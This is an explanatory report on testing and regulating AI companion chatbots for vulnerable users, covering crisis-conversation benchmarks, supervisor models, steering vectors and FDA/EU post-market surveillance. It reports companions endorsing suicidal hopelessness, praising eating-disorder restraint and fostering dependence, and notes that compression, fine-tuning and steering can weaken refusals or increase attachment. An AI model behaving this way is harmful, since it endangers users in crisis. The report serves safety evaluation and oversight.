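Testing how a companion behaves as a conversation gets worse takes more than single messages. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRROR-Eval, a test by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the research nonprofit FAR.AI. The team ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each between public chatbots and invented users in suicidal crisis. An open model played six characters, from teenagers to an elderly widow, at two stages, thinking about suicide and planning it. Another model, GPT-5.4, checked each reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as endorsing hopeless beliefs, and seven protective kinds, such as referring the user to help.

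The table gives the share of conversations in which each product received at least five harmful marks.

| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful marks |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, bully character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, best-friend character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

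Recognising a crisis did not reliably lead to a safe reply. Grok recognised the danger in 85% of conversations but still received five or more harmful marks in 82.5%. A phone that reported only whether its crisis check had gone off would not have revealed this problem.

The exact percentages may be inaccurate. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful and protective behaviour, but their review doesn't confirm that GPT-5.4 graded the actual conversations correctly. GPT-5.4 also comes from the same company as GPT-5.5, one of the safer models in the table, and Liao and colleagues acknowledge that a single judge could favour some providers. Still, the gap between the top and bottom of the table is probably too large to come from judge bias alone.

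In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) tested Replika on a wider range of problems. They created nine invented users with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, an eating disorder or the beliefs of the incel community, an online subculture of men who resent women for rejecting them. Apps can behave differently on a new account, so each invented user first had 40 introductory exchanges with Replika. The users then went through scenarios of up to 15 turns, drawn from a set of 25, which produced 1,674 pairs of messages and replies.

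A GPT-5 classifier judged 15.2% of Replika's replies harmful, although the paper's breakdown by type of user gives a total of about 14%. Over 90% of replies were supportive or echoed the user. Such replies were often harmless, but when a user stated an intention to do something risky, 72% of the supportive replies were harmful. In some eating-disorder scenarios, more than 60% of replies were harmful, typically because Replika praised the user's self-control. When Juneja and Lomidze repeated the test on Character.AI, they found 35.7% of its replies harmful.

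They also labelled 250 pairs by hand and found that the classifier agreed with their labels 86.8% of the time. This figure alone doesn't show that the classifier can detect harmful replies. If about 15% of the replies were harmful, a classifier that called every reply harmless would have agreed about 85% of the time. Readers would also need to know how many harmful replies the classifier missed and how many harmless ones it flagged.

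The two tests gave different results for how Replika handles explicit talk of suicide. Juneja and Lomidze found no harmful replies in their scenario about active suicidal thoughts. Liao and colleagues found that Replika averaged 6 harmful marks per conversation when the user was thinking about suicide and 18 when the user was planning it. The app may have changed between the tests, and MIRROR-Eval uses longer conversations and a more detailed list of harms. A maker that had run only one of these tests could have misjudged where its product was weakest.

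Both methods should work on a local companion, although neither team tested one. Juneja and Lomidze controlled Replika through an automated web browser because most companion apps don't let other software connect to them directly. A tester could automate an offline phone app in a similar way. The model playing the user can run on a server because the user is invented and no real person's data is exposed. Testers would need to test both a fresh installation and one with weeks of stored memories.

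Real users are less predictable than invented ones. In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) had 102 people use role-play companions for a week on a platform the researchers had built, then followed them for a week without it. The timing and length of risky exchanges varied more among participants who were more depressed, lonely or anxious at the start. The researchers concluded that fixed safeguards suit these users poorly. The study excluded people with serious mental health conditions, who might be even harder to protect with fixed safeguards.

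### Varying how strongly a model seeks a relationship

The tests so far grade what a companion writes, but to learn how its behaviour affects people, researchers have to change it and follow the users. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, with 2,028 British adults who talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

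The researchers adjusted the model with a *steering vector*. As a language model works out each word, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which the software adds to the internal ones to push the writing in a particular direction. If h is the model's internal state and v is the vector, the adjusted state is

h′ = h + λv,

where λ sets the dose. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. A positive λ makes it warmer and more likely to claim feelings and experiences of its own, while a negative λ makes it cold and formal. Written instructions could have had a similar effect, but participants would have found them easier to override.

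Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of five doses between −1 and +1. They also randomised whether people discussed emotional subjects or British politics, and whether the model could draw on earlier conversations.

At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference had fallen to 4 points. Attachment didn't fade in the same way. Averaged over the month, people with the relationship-seeking versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and by the end they wanted future AI companionship more than the others did. Both effects were strongest at a moderate dose of about 0.5. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 behaved as if it had a dose of 0.28, which is fairly close to the level that produced the most attachment.

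About 23% of participants became more attached to the model while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a possible sign of dependency. They estimate that one additional person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one. The estimate was one in 11 when users of the relationship-seeking version also talked about emotions and users of the distant version talked about politics. These are trends in questionnaire answers rather than clinical diagnoses.

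The month of warmer conversation had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. People who discussed emotional subjects ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with the single-conversation group suggests that this difference may reflect a small benefit from the political conversations rather than harm from the emotional ones, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies. The participants came from the general population, so the results may not hold for people who are already unwell.

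The experiment used Llama-3.1-70B, which is too large for a phone, but the technique works on any model whose weights a developer can access. The maker of a bundled model could use it to make a companion less relationship-seeking, and a hobbyist could use it to make one more so. An app that calls a platform model generally can't use it, because the system service doesn't expose the model's internal state. Giving the model access to earlier conversations had little effect on most outcomes, so removing a local companion's memory might do less to prevent attachment than its maker hoped.

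### Compression, fine-tuning and updates

A phone usually runs a compressed copy of a model, and good results for the original may not hold for the copy. Junyuan Hong and colleagues found in 2024 that models stored at 4 bits per number mostly kept their scores on a broad set of trustworthiness tests, while models at 3 bits did clearly worse. In 2025 Kejia Chen and colleagues found that several common compression methods could weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. They also found that repairing a small part of the model could restore much of what it had lost. Results for models compressed after training may not apply to Apple's 2-bit model, because Apple trained it to tolerate the compression.

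Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that further training, or *fine-tuning*, can weaken a model's safe behaviour even when the training material is ordinary, harmless sets of instructions and answers. Companion makers often want a warmer model, but Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues at the University of Oxford found in 2025 that models trained to sound warmer made more factual mistakes and agreed more often with users' false beliefs, especially when the user seemed sad.

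Most research of this kind uses factual questions or requests for dangerous information. Noticing distress is a different skill, and compression could affect it differently. A maker would need to run something like MIRROR-Eval on the exact file it plans to ship.

Updates need the same treatment, because a new model can be safer in one way and less safe in another. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, ran 14 scripted conversations five times each on three OpenAI cloud models. Between GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5-mini, the average score for detecting crises rose from 8.41 to 9.20 out of 10, while the score for avoiding unsafe advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28. An automated system gave the scores. The average changes are modest, but the differences at particular moments are larger. In a conversation with a child who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for crisis detection in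 the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

Developers who build apps on a platform model could catch some of these changes by rerunning the same scripted conversations after every system update.

### Safeguards that run beside the model

Developers can also add checks that run alongside the companion on the device. Those who use Apple's platform model get one such check automatically. Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), a talk for developers, describes four layers of protection:

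- Apple's own guardrails check everything that goes into the model and everything that comes out, and block harmful content.
- The developer's instructions tell the model how to behave, and Apple trained the model to follow them over the user's messages.
- The app controls how users' words reach the model, for instance by offering a list of ready-made prompts.
- The developer adds protections for the app's particular purpose, such as a list of forbidden words or a trained classifier.

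Apple compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, in which a problem gets through only if the holes line up. If two checks each missed 10% of dangerous replies and their mistakes were unrelated, only 1% would get past both. But if one check misses a vague hint of suicide, the other probably will too, so more than 1% would get past both.

A companion can make little use of the third layer, because its users expect to type whatever they like. When the first layer, the guardrails, blocks something, the app receives an error and the developer decides what to show the user. Apple suggests explaining that the app cannot process the request, possibly in a simple alert. That would be a poor reply to someone who has just described wanting to die, so a companion's developer would do better to show sources of help as well. The talk gives no error rates for the guardrails, so developers have to measure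 them with their own test messages.

A second model can also supervise the companion. In *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions*, Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues (2025) wrote a prompt called SHIELD that turns an ordinary language model into a supervisor. The supervisor reads the user's message and the companion's reply, then either leaves the reply unchanged or adds a warning. It checks for unhealthy emotional behaviour by the companion, such as encouraging dependence, manipulating the user into staying or discouraging human relationships, but does not assess whether the user is in crisis.

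The researchers sent 100 invented messages to five models and collected 498 usable replies. One researcher, who had experience as a psychotherapist, judged 64 of the replies inappropriate. SHIELD caught 38 of these, or 59%, and wrongly flagged 22 of the 433 appropriate replies that it assessed, or 5%. Its *positive predictive value*, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 63%. That share depends on how common inappropriate replies are, and they made up about 13% of the test. If only 1% of a companion's replies were inappropriate, about one alarm in ten would be correct at the same error rates.

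SHIELD's results also depended heavily on the supervising model and the wording of the prompt. The main results came from Llama 4 Scout, which is far too large for a phone. Llama 3.1 8B, which would fit on many laptops, caught between 50% and 59% of the inappropriate replies, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. Llama Guard 4, Meta's content-moderation model, caught none, probably because it screens for more obvious kinds of harm. The most detailed prompt caught twice as many bad replies as the shortest, but longer prompts mean longer waits on small devices.

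Most of the false alarms came from replies by Gemma 3 1B, the smallest of the five companion models and the one best suited to a phone. SHIELD flagged about one in six of that model's appropriate replies. Ben-Zion and colleagues tested only single exchanges, so their results do not show whether SHIELD would detect a companion gradually making someone more dependent.

Wei, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *MoPHES*, built a system that runs entirely on an Android phone. It uses two Chinese-language models, each with 0.5 billion parameters and compressed to 280 megabytes. One talks to the user. After every five turns, the other rates the user's anxiety and depression on a four-level scale from minimal to severe, and saves the result on the phone. On a high-end phone with 16 gigabytes of memory, each rating took about 4 seconds.

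In a test on 200 written samples, the rating module chose the right level of depression 63% of the time and the right level of anxiety 80.5% of the time. The anxiety figure is less impressive because 144 of the samples showed moderate anxiety, so a program that always answered "moderate" would have scored 72%. The researchers also appear to have measured accuracy on a data-centre chip rather than with the compressed copies on the phone.

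Only nine of the samples came from people with neither condition, too few to measure the false-alarm rate. Even if the module had rated all nine correctly, it could wrongly flag up to 28% of such users, at 95% confidence. Wei and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the talking module's replies for safety, but nearly every model they compared got full or almost full marks, so the test could not distinguish safer models from less safe ones. MoPHES shows that a phone can run a second model to assess its user, but it provides little evidence that such a small model can detect a crisis.

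### Why most alarms would be false

In any given week, very few of a companion's users will be in crisis, so even an accurate check will produce mostly false alarms. For example, a check might have a *sensitivity* of 90%, meaning it catches 90% of users in crisis, and a *specificity* of 99%, meaning it correctly ignores 99% of everyone else. Both figures are much better than SHIELD's, although SHIELD has a different task. This example applies the check to 100,000 user-weeks (one user-week is one person using the app for one week) and assumes that OpenAI's 0.15% rate for ChatGPT applies.

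| | Check goes off | Check stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In crisis | 135 | 15 | 150 |
| Not in crisis | about 1,000 | about 98,850 | 99,850 |

The check goes off about 1,135 times, and 135 of these alarms are correct, so its positive predictive value is 12%. In general, if s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and π the share of users in crisis,

positive predictive value = sπ / (sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)).

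Reducing false alarms would raise the share of alarms that are real crises much more than catching more crises would. A sensitivity of 100% would raise that share to only 13%, while a specificity of 99.9% would raise it to 57%. To show with 95% confidence that a check's specificity was at least 99.9%, a maker would need about 3,000 ordinary user-weeks without a single false alarm. Few makers of offline apps will have that many weeks of conversation that users have agreed to share.

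How often the check's flags are correct also depends on who uses the app. In an app for people with depression, 1.5% of users might be in crisis each week, ten times the ChatGPT rate. In that case, 58% of the same check's flags would be correct.

Published error rates can mislead if they are given per message rather than per week. If an app wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages at random, a user who sends 100 harmless messages a week has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm each week. To keep that weekly chance at 1%, the app could flag only about one harmless message in 10,000.

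### What a device can do after an alarm

The damage from a false alarm depends on what the device does next.

| Response | If the user is in crisis | If the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Show a helpline | Gives a route to trained help, but the user has to make the call | Interrupts briefly; repeated notices teach users to ignore them |
| Pause or end the chat | Stops a harmful exchange, but may leave the person alone | Takes away company for no reason and discourages honesty |
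| Contact a person the user chose | Brings in someone who can check on them | Frightens that person and reveals something private |

Showing a helpline does the least harm in a false alarm, so a maker can do it often. It also works offline, although a device that never updates may show a number that no longer works. The notice must be specific to be useful. In tests for Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026), one app repeatedly urged users in crisis to contact a helpline but never gave a number.

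Ending the conversation is harder to justify. Common Sense Media found that users could open a new chat, which had no record of the crisis. A local app could avoid this by saving a note on the phone, but it would have to protect the note from the automatic deletion that some memory systems use. It would also have to be able to find the note again. Wysa, a mental health app with more than 6 million users, asked a tester to write a safety plan and later the same day reported that it could not find one.

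A gentler pause may be more useful. Alongside, an app that American schools give pupils, closes the chat after 60 messages in three hours and directs the pupil to emergency help if needed. A local app could do the same, and the limit would not depend on an unreliable check for whether the user is in crisis.

Contacting someone could help most in a real crisis, but it also does the most damage when the alarm is false. If the app in the worked example contacted someone after every alarm, it would send about seven false messages for each correct one. A false message could reveal that the user confides in an AI, or reach a partner or parent the user now fears. These risks remain even if the user agreed to the contact when installing the app, because relationships change. A toy with no connection can't use this safeguard.

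Asking the user first would prevent many of the false messages. Suppose the app responds to each alarm by asking whether the person is thinking about suicide, and 90% of those in crisis say yes, along with 5% of the others. The app would contact someone in about 122 real crises and 50 false alarms, so 71% of its messages would be justified. The number of crises in which it contacts nobody would rise from 15 to about 28, and could rise further if people learned that saying yes alerts somebody.

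Alongside offers a good model for the message. When it refers a pupil to a school counsellor, it explains that the counsellor will see the pupil's answers to a set of safety questions but not the earlier chat, and asks whether the pupil wants to add anything. A phone could let an adult approve a message to a friend in the same way.

Cloud services can have a trained person review an alert and decide how to respond. Common Sense Media simulated crises in Alongside and in Sonar, a school service in which human coaches write to pupils with help from AI. In both, a person contacted the test account's guardian and notified the school within 15 minutes of the first disclosure. Sonar's staff can also judge whether contacting a parent might endanger a child, which a phone cannot reliably do on its own.

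Human review can fail too. In the same tests, Alongside labelled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None", and a counsellor could easily have missed it on the dashboard. At busy times, a Sonar coach may have 30 or more conversations open within an hour, and Common Sense Media warns that coaches could start approving the AI's suggested replies without thinking them through. A friend alerted by someone's phone has less training than these reviewers and usually less information, and gets no alert if the phone's check misses the crisis.

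## Surveillance records and rules for medical devices

Testing a companion before release cannot show how it will affect the people who later use it at home. Makers of medical devices have faced this problem for decades, because a glucose meter or a breathing machine can also fail at home, where its maker cannot see it. Regulators therefore require *post-market surveillance*, which means systematically collecting and reviewing safety information about a product after it goes on sale. Much of this system is older than internet-connected devices, so parts of it could suit a companion that sends no data back to its maker. Most companions are not covered, though, because their makers do not claim to treat anything.

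### When a chatbot becomes a medical device

In American law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a disease or other condition. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains this test in a briefing for its advisers, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025). *Intended use* means the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling, and the FDA can infer it from the product's advertising, its design or how it is sold. A maker that sells an app as company for lonely evenings makes no medical claim, but selling the same app as a treatment for depression makes it a device.

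Congress has excluded from the legal definition of a medical device any software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. Under its general wellness policy, last revised in January 2026, the FDA also does not apply device rules to low-risk products whose makers claim only that they help with things like relaxation, stress or sleep. A maker may say that a healthy routine can help people live well with anxiety, but not that its product treats an anxiety disorder. Some other products are legally devices, but the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules because the risk is low. One of its examples is an app that offers people with a psychiatric diagnosis a coping "skill of the day" when they feel more anxious.

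These exclusions cover most of the market. The FDA's briefing cites estimates of tens of thousands of mental health apps. By November 2025, the agency had authorised fewer than 20 digital mental health devices, none of which used AI.

European Union law is similar. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 applies to software whose manufacturer intends a medical purpose, as shown by its labels, instructions and sales material, and it excludes software for lifestyle and well-being. Britain's rules also depend on the manufacturer's stated purpose. In guidance from February 2025, its Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) added that mental health software must do something reasonably complex to count as a medical device, so an app that only displays general information does not qualify.

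Some local systems would probably qualify as medical devices. Bandara and colleagues designed their phone app to support psychiatric diagnosis, which is a medical purpose in all three places. A general platform model has no medical purpose, but an app that uses one to treat depression would be a device, and its maker would be responsible for it. A self-assembled companion has no manufacturer to hold responsible, even if its owner has written "you are my therapist" on the character card. Insulin systems that people with diabetes build for themselves raise the same problem.

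The FDA's minutes of a public meeting in November 2025, *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), record a disagreement about whether this boundary makes sense. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, argued that the categories overlap and that a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Sneha Dave, of the patients' group Generation Patient, wanted the FDA to regulate AI companions as medical devices because many young people with chronic conditions already use them for mental health support. Thomas Hull, from the company that makes the support app Ash, replied that existing policy deals with the main risks of low-risk wellness products. He said Ash repeatedly tells users that it cannot diagnose them.

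An advantage of a test based on claims is that a regulator can apply it to an offline product by reading the packaging. But the test ignores what people use the product for. A chatbot may also begin with general information and become more directive during a conversation, as the FDA has noted, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The maker of an offline companion would not know how often that happened.

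The boundary may also discourage makers from adding safeguards. A companion that rates its user's depression, as Wei and colleagues' phone system does, comes closer to diagnosis than one that does not. A cautious company might leave the rating out to stay within the wellness policy, and its users would lose a check that could have led them to help.

### Complaints and mandatory reports

Suppose the offline app whose user wrote about not wanting to keep going were a medical device, and her sister complained to its maker. American quality rules, which have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485 since February 2026, would require the maker to record the complaint and decide whether to investigate it and whether to tell the FDA. The maker must report any information that reasonably suggests its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, even if there is no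 proof and the sister did not keep the conversation.

The table shows the longest a manufacturer may wait after learning of an event.

| Event | United States | European Union and Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 30 days | 10 days |
| Serious injury | 30 days | 15 days, or 10 if the deterioration was unexpected |
| Malfunction that could cause serious harm | 30 days, though some makers may send quarterly summaries | 15 days |
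| Most urgent cases | 5 working days, if the maker must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm | 2 days, for a serious threat to public health |

Great Britain adopted its current deadlines in June 2025, and Northern Ireland follows the EU's. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the EU's 15-day limit to 30 days.

All these deadlines depend on the maker learning of a problem, and the maker of an offline companion usually has to wait for someone to report one. Hospitals and nursing homes must report serious events involving the devices they use, but this doesn't help with a companion used at home. The FDA encourages but does not require patients and carers to report, and the public reports only a small part of the harm.

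European rules require more of a manufacturer that receives no reports. Manufacturers must gather safety data "actively and systematically" under a written plan, so the maker of an offline device could not simply wait for users to write in. It could survey buyers or recruit a volunteer panel without connecting the device to anything.

Many of a companion's possible harms would not trigger a report in any of these places. In American law, a serious injury is one that threatens life, causes permanent damage, or needs medical treatment to prevent such damage. A user who gradually stops seeing friends has suffered none of these. Kirk and colleagues found that some people grew more attached to a chatbot while liking it less. A maker could see this in thousands of users without having a reportable event.

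### Looking for trends

The EU and Great Britain deal with part of this problem through trend reports. A manufacturer must tell the regulator about a statistically significant rise in incidents that are not individually serious if the rise could affect the balance of benefit and risk. American manufacturers must also analyse complaints for recurring problems, but they have no general duty to report a trend.

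Suppose a maker usually receives four complaints a quarter about cold or dismissive replies, and then receives nine. If complaints arrive independently and at a steady rate, chance alone would produce nine or more in only about 2% of quarters, so the maker should investigate. But if the number of users had doubled, the maker would expect eight complaints, and nine or more would arrive in about 41% of quarters.

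A maker therefore needs to know how many people use its product. The maker of an offline toy knows how many it has sold but not how many are still in use. An app maker can see downloads, but these also overstate use. A private count of active phones would largely solve this for apps that can send data, and it would reveal much less about the user than a count of crises.

### Corrections, recalls and follow-up studies

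A maker can recall a faulty device without taking it back, because in American usage a recall includes a *correction*, such as a software update that repairs the device where it is. A maker that corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health must report this to the FDA within 10 working days of starting. The FDA then places the recall in one of three classes. Class I covers faults with a reasonable probability of causing death or serious harm. Most recalls are voluntary, but the agency can order one.

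An app's maker could send a correction as an ordinary update, but the maker of a toy with no connection would have to ask owners to return it or load the new software from a memory card. The maker also has to check that its warnings are reaching people, which is difficult without a list of owners. Philips had this trouble with a much simpler product, breathing machines, many of them used at home for sleep apnoea. It recalled millions of them in June 2021 because the foam inside could break down. In March 2022 the FDA judged the company's efforts to notify people inadequate and ordered it to do more.

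An offline companion could at least warn its user without outside help. The maker could give each version of the model an expiry date, after which the app asks the user to look for an update. Shutting down at that date would be safer if the model were dangerous, but would also cut off someone who relies on the app for company.

Regulators can also order studies. The FDA may require one for a moderate- or high-risk device if a failure would probably have serious health consequences, or if the maker expects many children to use it. The maker then has 30 days to submit a plan. European rules require many manufacturers to keep collecting clinical data after sale. A follow-up study suits an offline companion better than most kinds of surveillance, because participants agree to take part and researchers can interview them. A maker could enrol a few hundred buyers at purchase, question them every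 three months and ask to examine the device if something went wrong. That sample would be too small to measure rare events such as suicide attempts, but with a suitable comparison group it would be large enough to detect a large change in loneliness or dependence.

### Approving changes in advance

A maker that wants to change an authorised device may need new permission from the FDA, which could delay an urgent repair. Since 2022, American law has let the agency approve a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes future changes that the maker can then carry out without a new application. The plan also sets out how the maker will test each change and assesses its benefits and risks.

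For a companion that treats depression, a plan might allow the maker to update helpline numbers, adjust the crisis check and replace the compressed model with a newer version. Before each release, the maker would run a fixed set of simulated crises on the exact file it planned to ship. If the new version missed more crises than the old one, the maker could not release it under the plan. The maker would normally need a new application to extend treatment to a different illness.

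The FDA's briefing for its advisers adds that the agency would want limits on automatic updates, a way to track performance afterwards, and notice to users when a change takes effect. The maker of an offline product can meet all of these except tracking performance. It also needs to prepare early, because it has to submit the plan with its first application, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026).

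These plans fit a bundled model much better than a platform model, because the maker of a medical app cannot list in advance the changes that Apple or Google will make. The FDA has asked for ideas on this problem, including contracts and technical controls, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). For example, the app could check the model's version each time it opens and, if the version has changed, offer only pre-written help until the maker has tested the new one. A simpler answer is to ship a model with the app, though this makes the download larger.

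### What reports about AI devices contain

Many American reports on AI medical devices already on sale contain too little information to use. In a 2024 study, Jessica Handley and colleagues reviewed 429 of these reports. They judged that 108 (25%) described an event that might have involved the AI, while another 148 (34%) did not contain enough information to tell.

David Lyell and colleagues examined 266 safety events involving machine-learning devices, reported between 2015 and 2021. Most concerned the data going into the device, such as a poor-quality scan, rather than the algorithm. Problems with how people used the device made up 7% of the events but were about four times as likely to involve harm. In 2025 Boris Babic and colleagues studied reports on roughly 950 AI devices and found that nearly all the reports concerned a handful of products. The other devices may have been safe, or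 people may not have noticed or reported their faults.

Recalls are easier to count because the maker has already accepted that something is wrong. Branden Lee and colleagues, also in 2025, found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 AI devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the device's authorisation, and devices whose makers had reported no clinical testing were more likely to be recalled. This is some evidence against relying on surveillance to make up for limited testing.

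Most of these devices analyse medical images or signals, and a hospital can usually keep the scan and run it through the software again. To reproduce a companion's reply, an investigator would need the model file, the character card, the stored memories, the settings and the conversation itself. A user's report that "it told me to give up" is serious, but the maker can do little with that sentence alone. The app could automatically attach the version numbers and settings to a report and let the user choose which messages to include.

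### What the FDA's advisers recommended

At its November 2025 meeting, the advisory committee discussed a hypothetical prescription chatbot that treats major depression in adults who are not in therapy and use it alone at home. Members saw benefits, especially for people who cannot get a therapist, but worried about missed signs of self-harm, false or unsafe advice, and overuse.

The committee wanted strong monitoring after sale. According to the minutes, this meant tracking changes in the chatbot's performance and signs of overuse, giving patients and clinicians clear ways to report harm, and checking that the product had not drifted beyond its approved use. A second FDA account, the *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), adds that the prescriber should be able to get information about the patient's use, which could include symptoms and how closely the patient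 followed the treatment.

A prescribed companion could provide much of this offline, since the patient could bring the phone to an appointment. The committee also considered versions that people could buy without a prescription, that diagnosed depression themselves, or that treated several conditions, and judged all of them much riskier than the prescription product. An offline version sold without a prescription would also have no prescriber to read its records. The members were even more cautious about children, for whom they wanted large trials and continuous oversight by a clinician.

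The best-known trial evidence discussed at the meeting was for Therabot, a chatbot that improved symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders in a randomised trial. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth College said his team read all the messages in near real time and stepped in when necessary. Because the trial tested Therabot with clinicians watching, a company that put a similar model on an offline phone could not assume that it would be as safe.

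Two speakers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wanted the FDA to require a testing interface on every such product so that outside researchers could simulate crises. This proposal suits local models well because an outside laboratory could test the same file that users have.

No generative AI device for mental health had FDA authorisation at the time of the meeting. In September 2026, the trade publication MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

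### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring afterwards

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI medical devices of all kinds. The agency's page for it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, stresses that the paper is not guidance and does not change policy.

The paper sorts a device's functions by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. A heart-risk score ranks low for independence, a firm instruction to go to hospital ranks higher, and software that prescribes a drug by itself ranks highest. Before sale, makers would test a device in two stages, loosely modelled on the training of doctors. Benchmarks would serve as the written exams, and evidence from real or simulated patients as the supervised practice.

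The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device before sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. A reasonable argument for this is that an open-ended chatbot can receive more kinds of message than anyone could test, and that a long wait for perfect evidence harms patients who have no other treatment. Crowell & Moring list three forms of monitoring under consideration, some of which would work much better than others on an offline companion.

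| Monitoring method | What it needs | On an offline companion |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating benchmarks at intervals | The model and its settings | Works, and outsiders can do it if they have the file |
| Clinicians reviewing a sample of real conversations | Conversations | Works only for users who agree to share them |
| Watching for a decline in performance | Information about users and their circumstances | Works only in part, through surveys, complaints and volunteers |

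Repeating a benchmark is of limited use if the model never changes. Apart from random variation in its replies, the model will get the same score on the same questions every year, even if its users change a great deal. Suppose a crisis check catches 90% of crises among adults and 60% among teenagers, whose slang it detects less reliably. If teenagers account for 5% of crises at launch, the check catches 88.5% overall. If the companion then becomes popular in schools and teenagers' share of crises rises to 40%, it catches only 78%. The benchmark would still give 88.5%, because its invented users would still reflect the original mix.

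A helpline may also close, or a new drug may come into use after the model was trained. The companion's store of memories grows, so after a year the model may be working from a prompt that no tester tried. A maker could catch some of these problems by regularly writing new test cases, but it would need another source of information to know what to test.

Clinician review would find problems that nobody had thought to test for, but it is a poor way to measure rare failures, even when a maker has every conversation. If a model mishandles the crises of 0.015% of users in a given week, as in the earlier example, clinicians would have to read about 20,000 user-weeks of conversations without finding a failure to rule out a higher rate. At ten minutes per user-week, this would take more than 3,300 hours. Reviewers would do better to focus on conversations that the crisis check has flagged, plus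 a random sample of the rest to look for crises it missed.

Accepting more uncertainty at the start is therefore a bad trade for most offline companions, because the regulator would mainly get benchmark results that the maker could have supplied before sale. The regulator would do better to ask for stronger evidence beforehand on a device that sends no data back, or to authorise it first for patients whose clinician can examine the device regularly.

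The FDA also might not go through with the idea. In *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), Adrienne Lenz, a device regulation specialist at a law firm, notes that the agency has previously offered to accept data collected later in place of certainty up front, but in her experience has been reluctant to do it. She adds that the new monitoring might need new legal powers. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen had objected to the principle itself at the advisory meeting, arguing that the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates the problems later, and that makers should have to deal with changes in a model's behaviour before sale.

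The FDA has begun to try a version of the exchange in a pilot called TEMPO, which it announced in December 2025. Selected makers can supply digital devices to some Medicare patients before authorisation while they collect data on how the devices perform. The pilot covers behavioural health among other areas, and is not specific to generative AI. Yesil Science's blog post *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) describes medical AI as now reaching patients before its safety is proven, but the post is a second-hand account and weak evidence of what the FDA has allowed.

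The FDA aims to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. Even then, a companion's maker may not know whether its product is a medical device. Covington's lawyers point out that the discussion paper leaves open which generative AI functions are medical devices.

### Who should do the monitoring

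*GenAI*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), reports that the discussion paper drew more than 500 comments. One dispute is over who should be responsible once a device is in use. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to answer for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools. The argument is persuasive for testing, since a family doctor cannot run thousands of simulated crises. But when a companion works offline, the developer knows no more than the doctor about what happens in the patient's home, and a doctor who sees the patient every month may know more.

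Businesses worry more about the burden of the rules. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that small differences in how a maker describes a product could lead to very different requirements, encouraging companies to design around the categories. It also objects to treating a tool as riskier just because patients use it. The Chamber argues that risk should depend on how an output leads to a clinical decision and whether a qualified person reviews it before the decision. An offline companion that advises someone alone at night has no such reviewer, so it would rank as fairly risky even by the Chamber's reasoning.

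Similar disagreements had come up in an earlier FDA consultation on how AI devices perform in practice. Patients asked for stronger reporting after sale, medical groups said manufacturers should be responsible for it, and device companies wanted the FDA to rely on its existing rules, according to MedTech Dive. The American Hospital Association suggested that a detailed monitoring plan from the manufacturer could make clearance quicker, the trade magazine 24x7 reported. That suggestion was close to the FDA's later idea.

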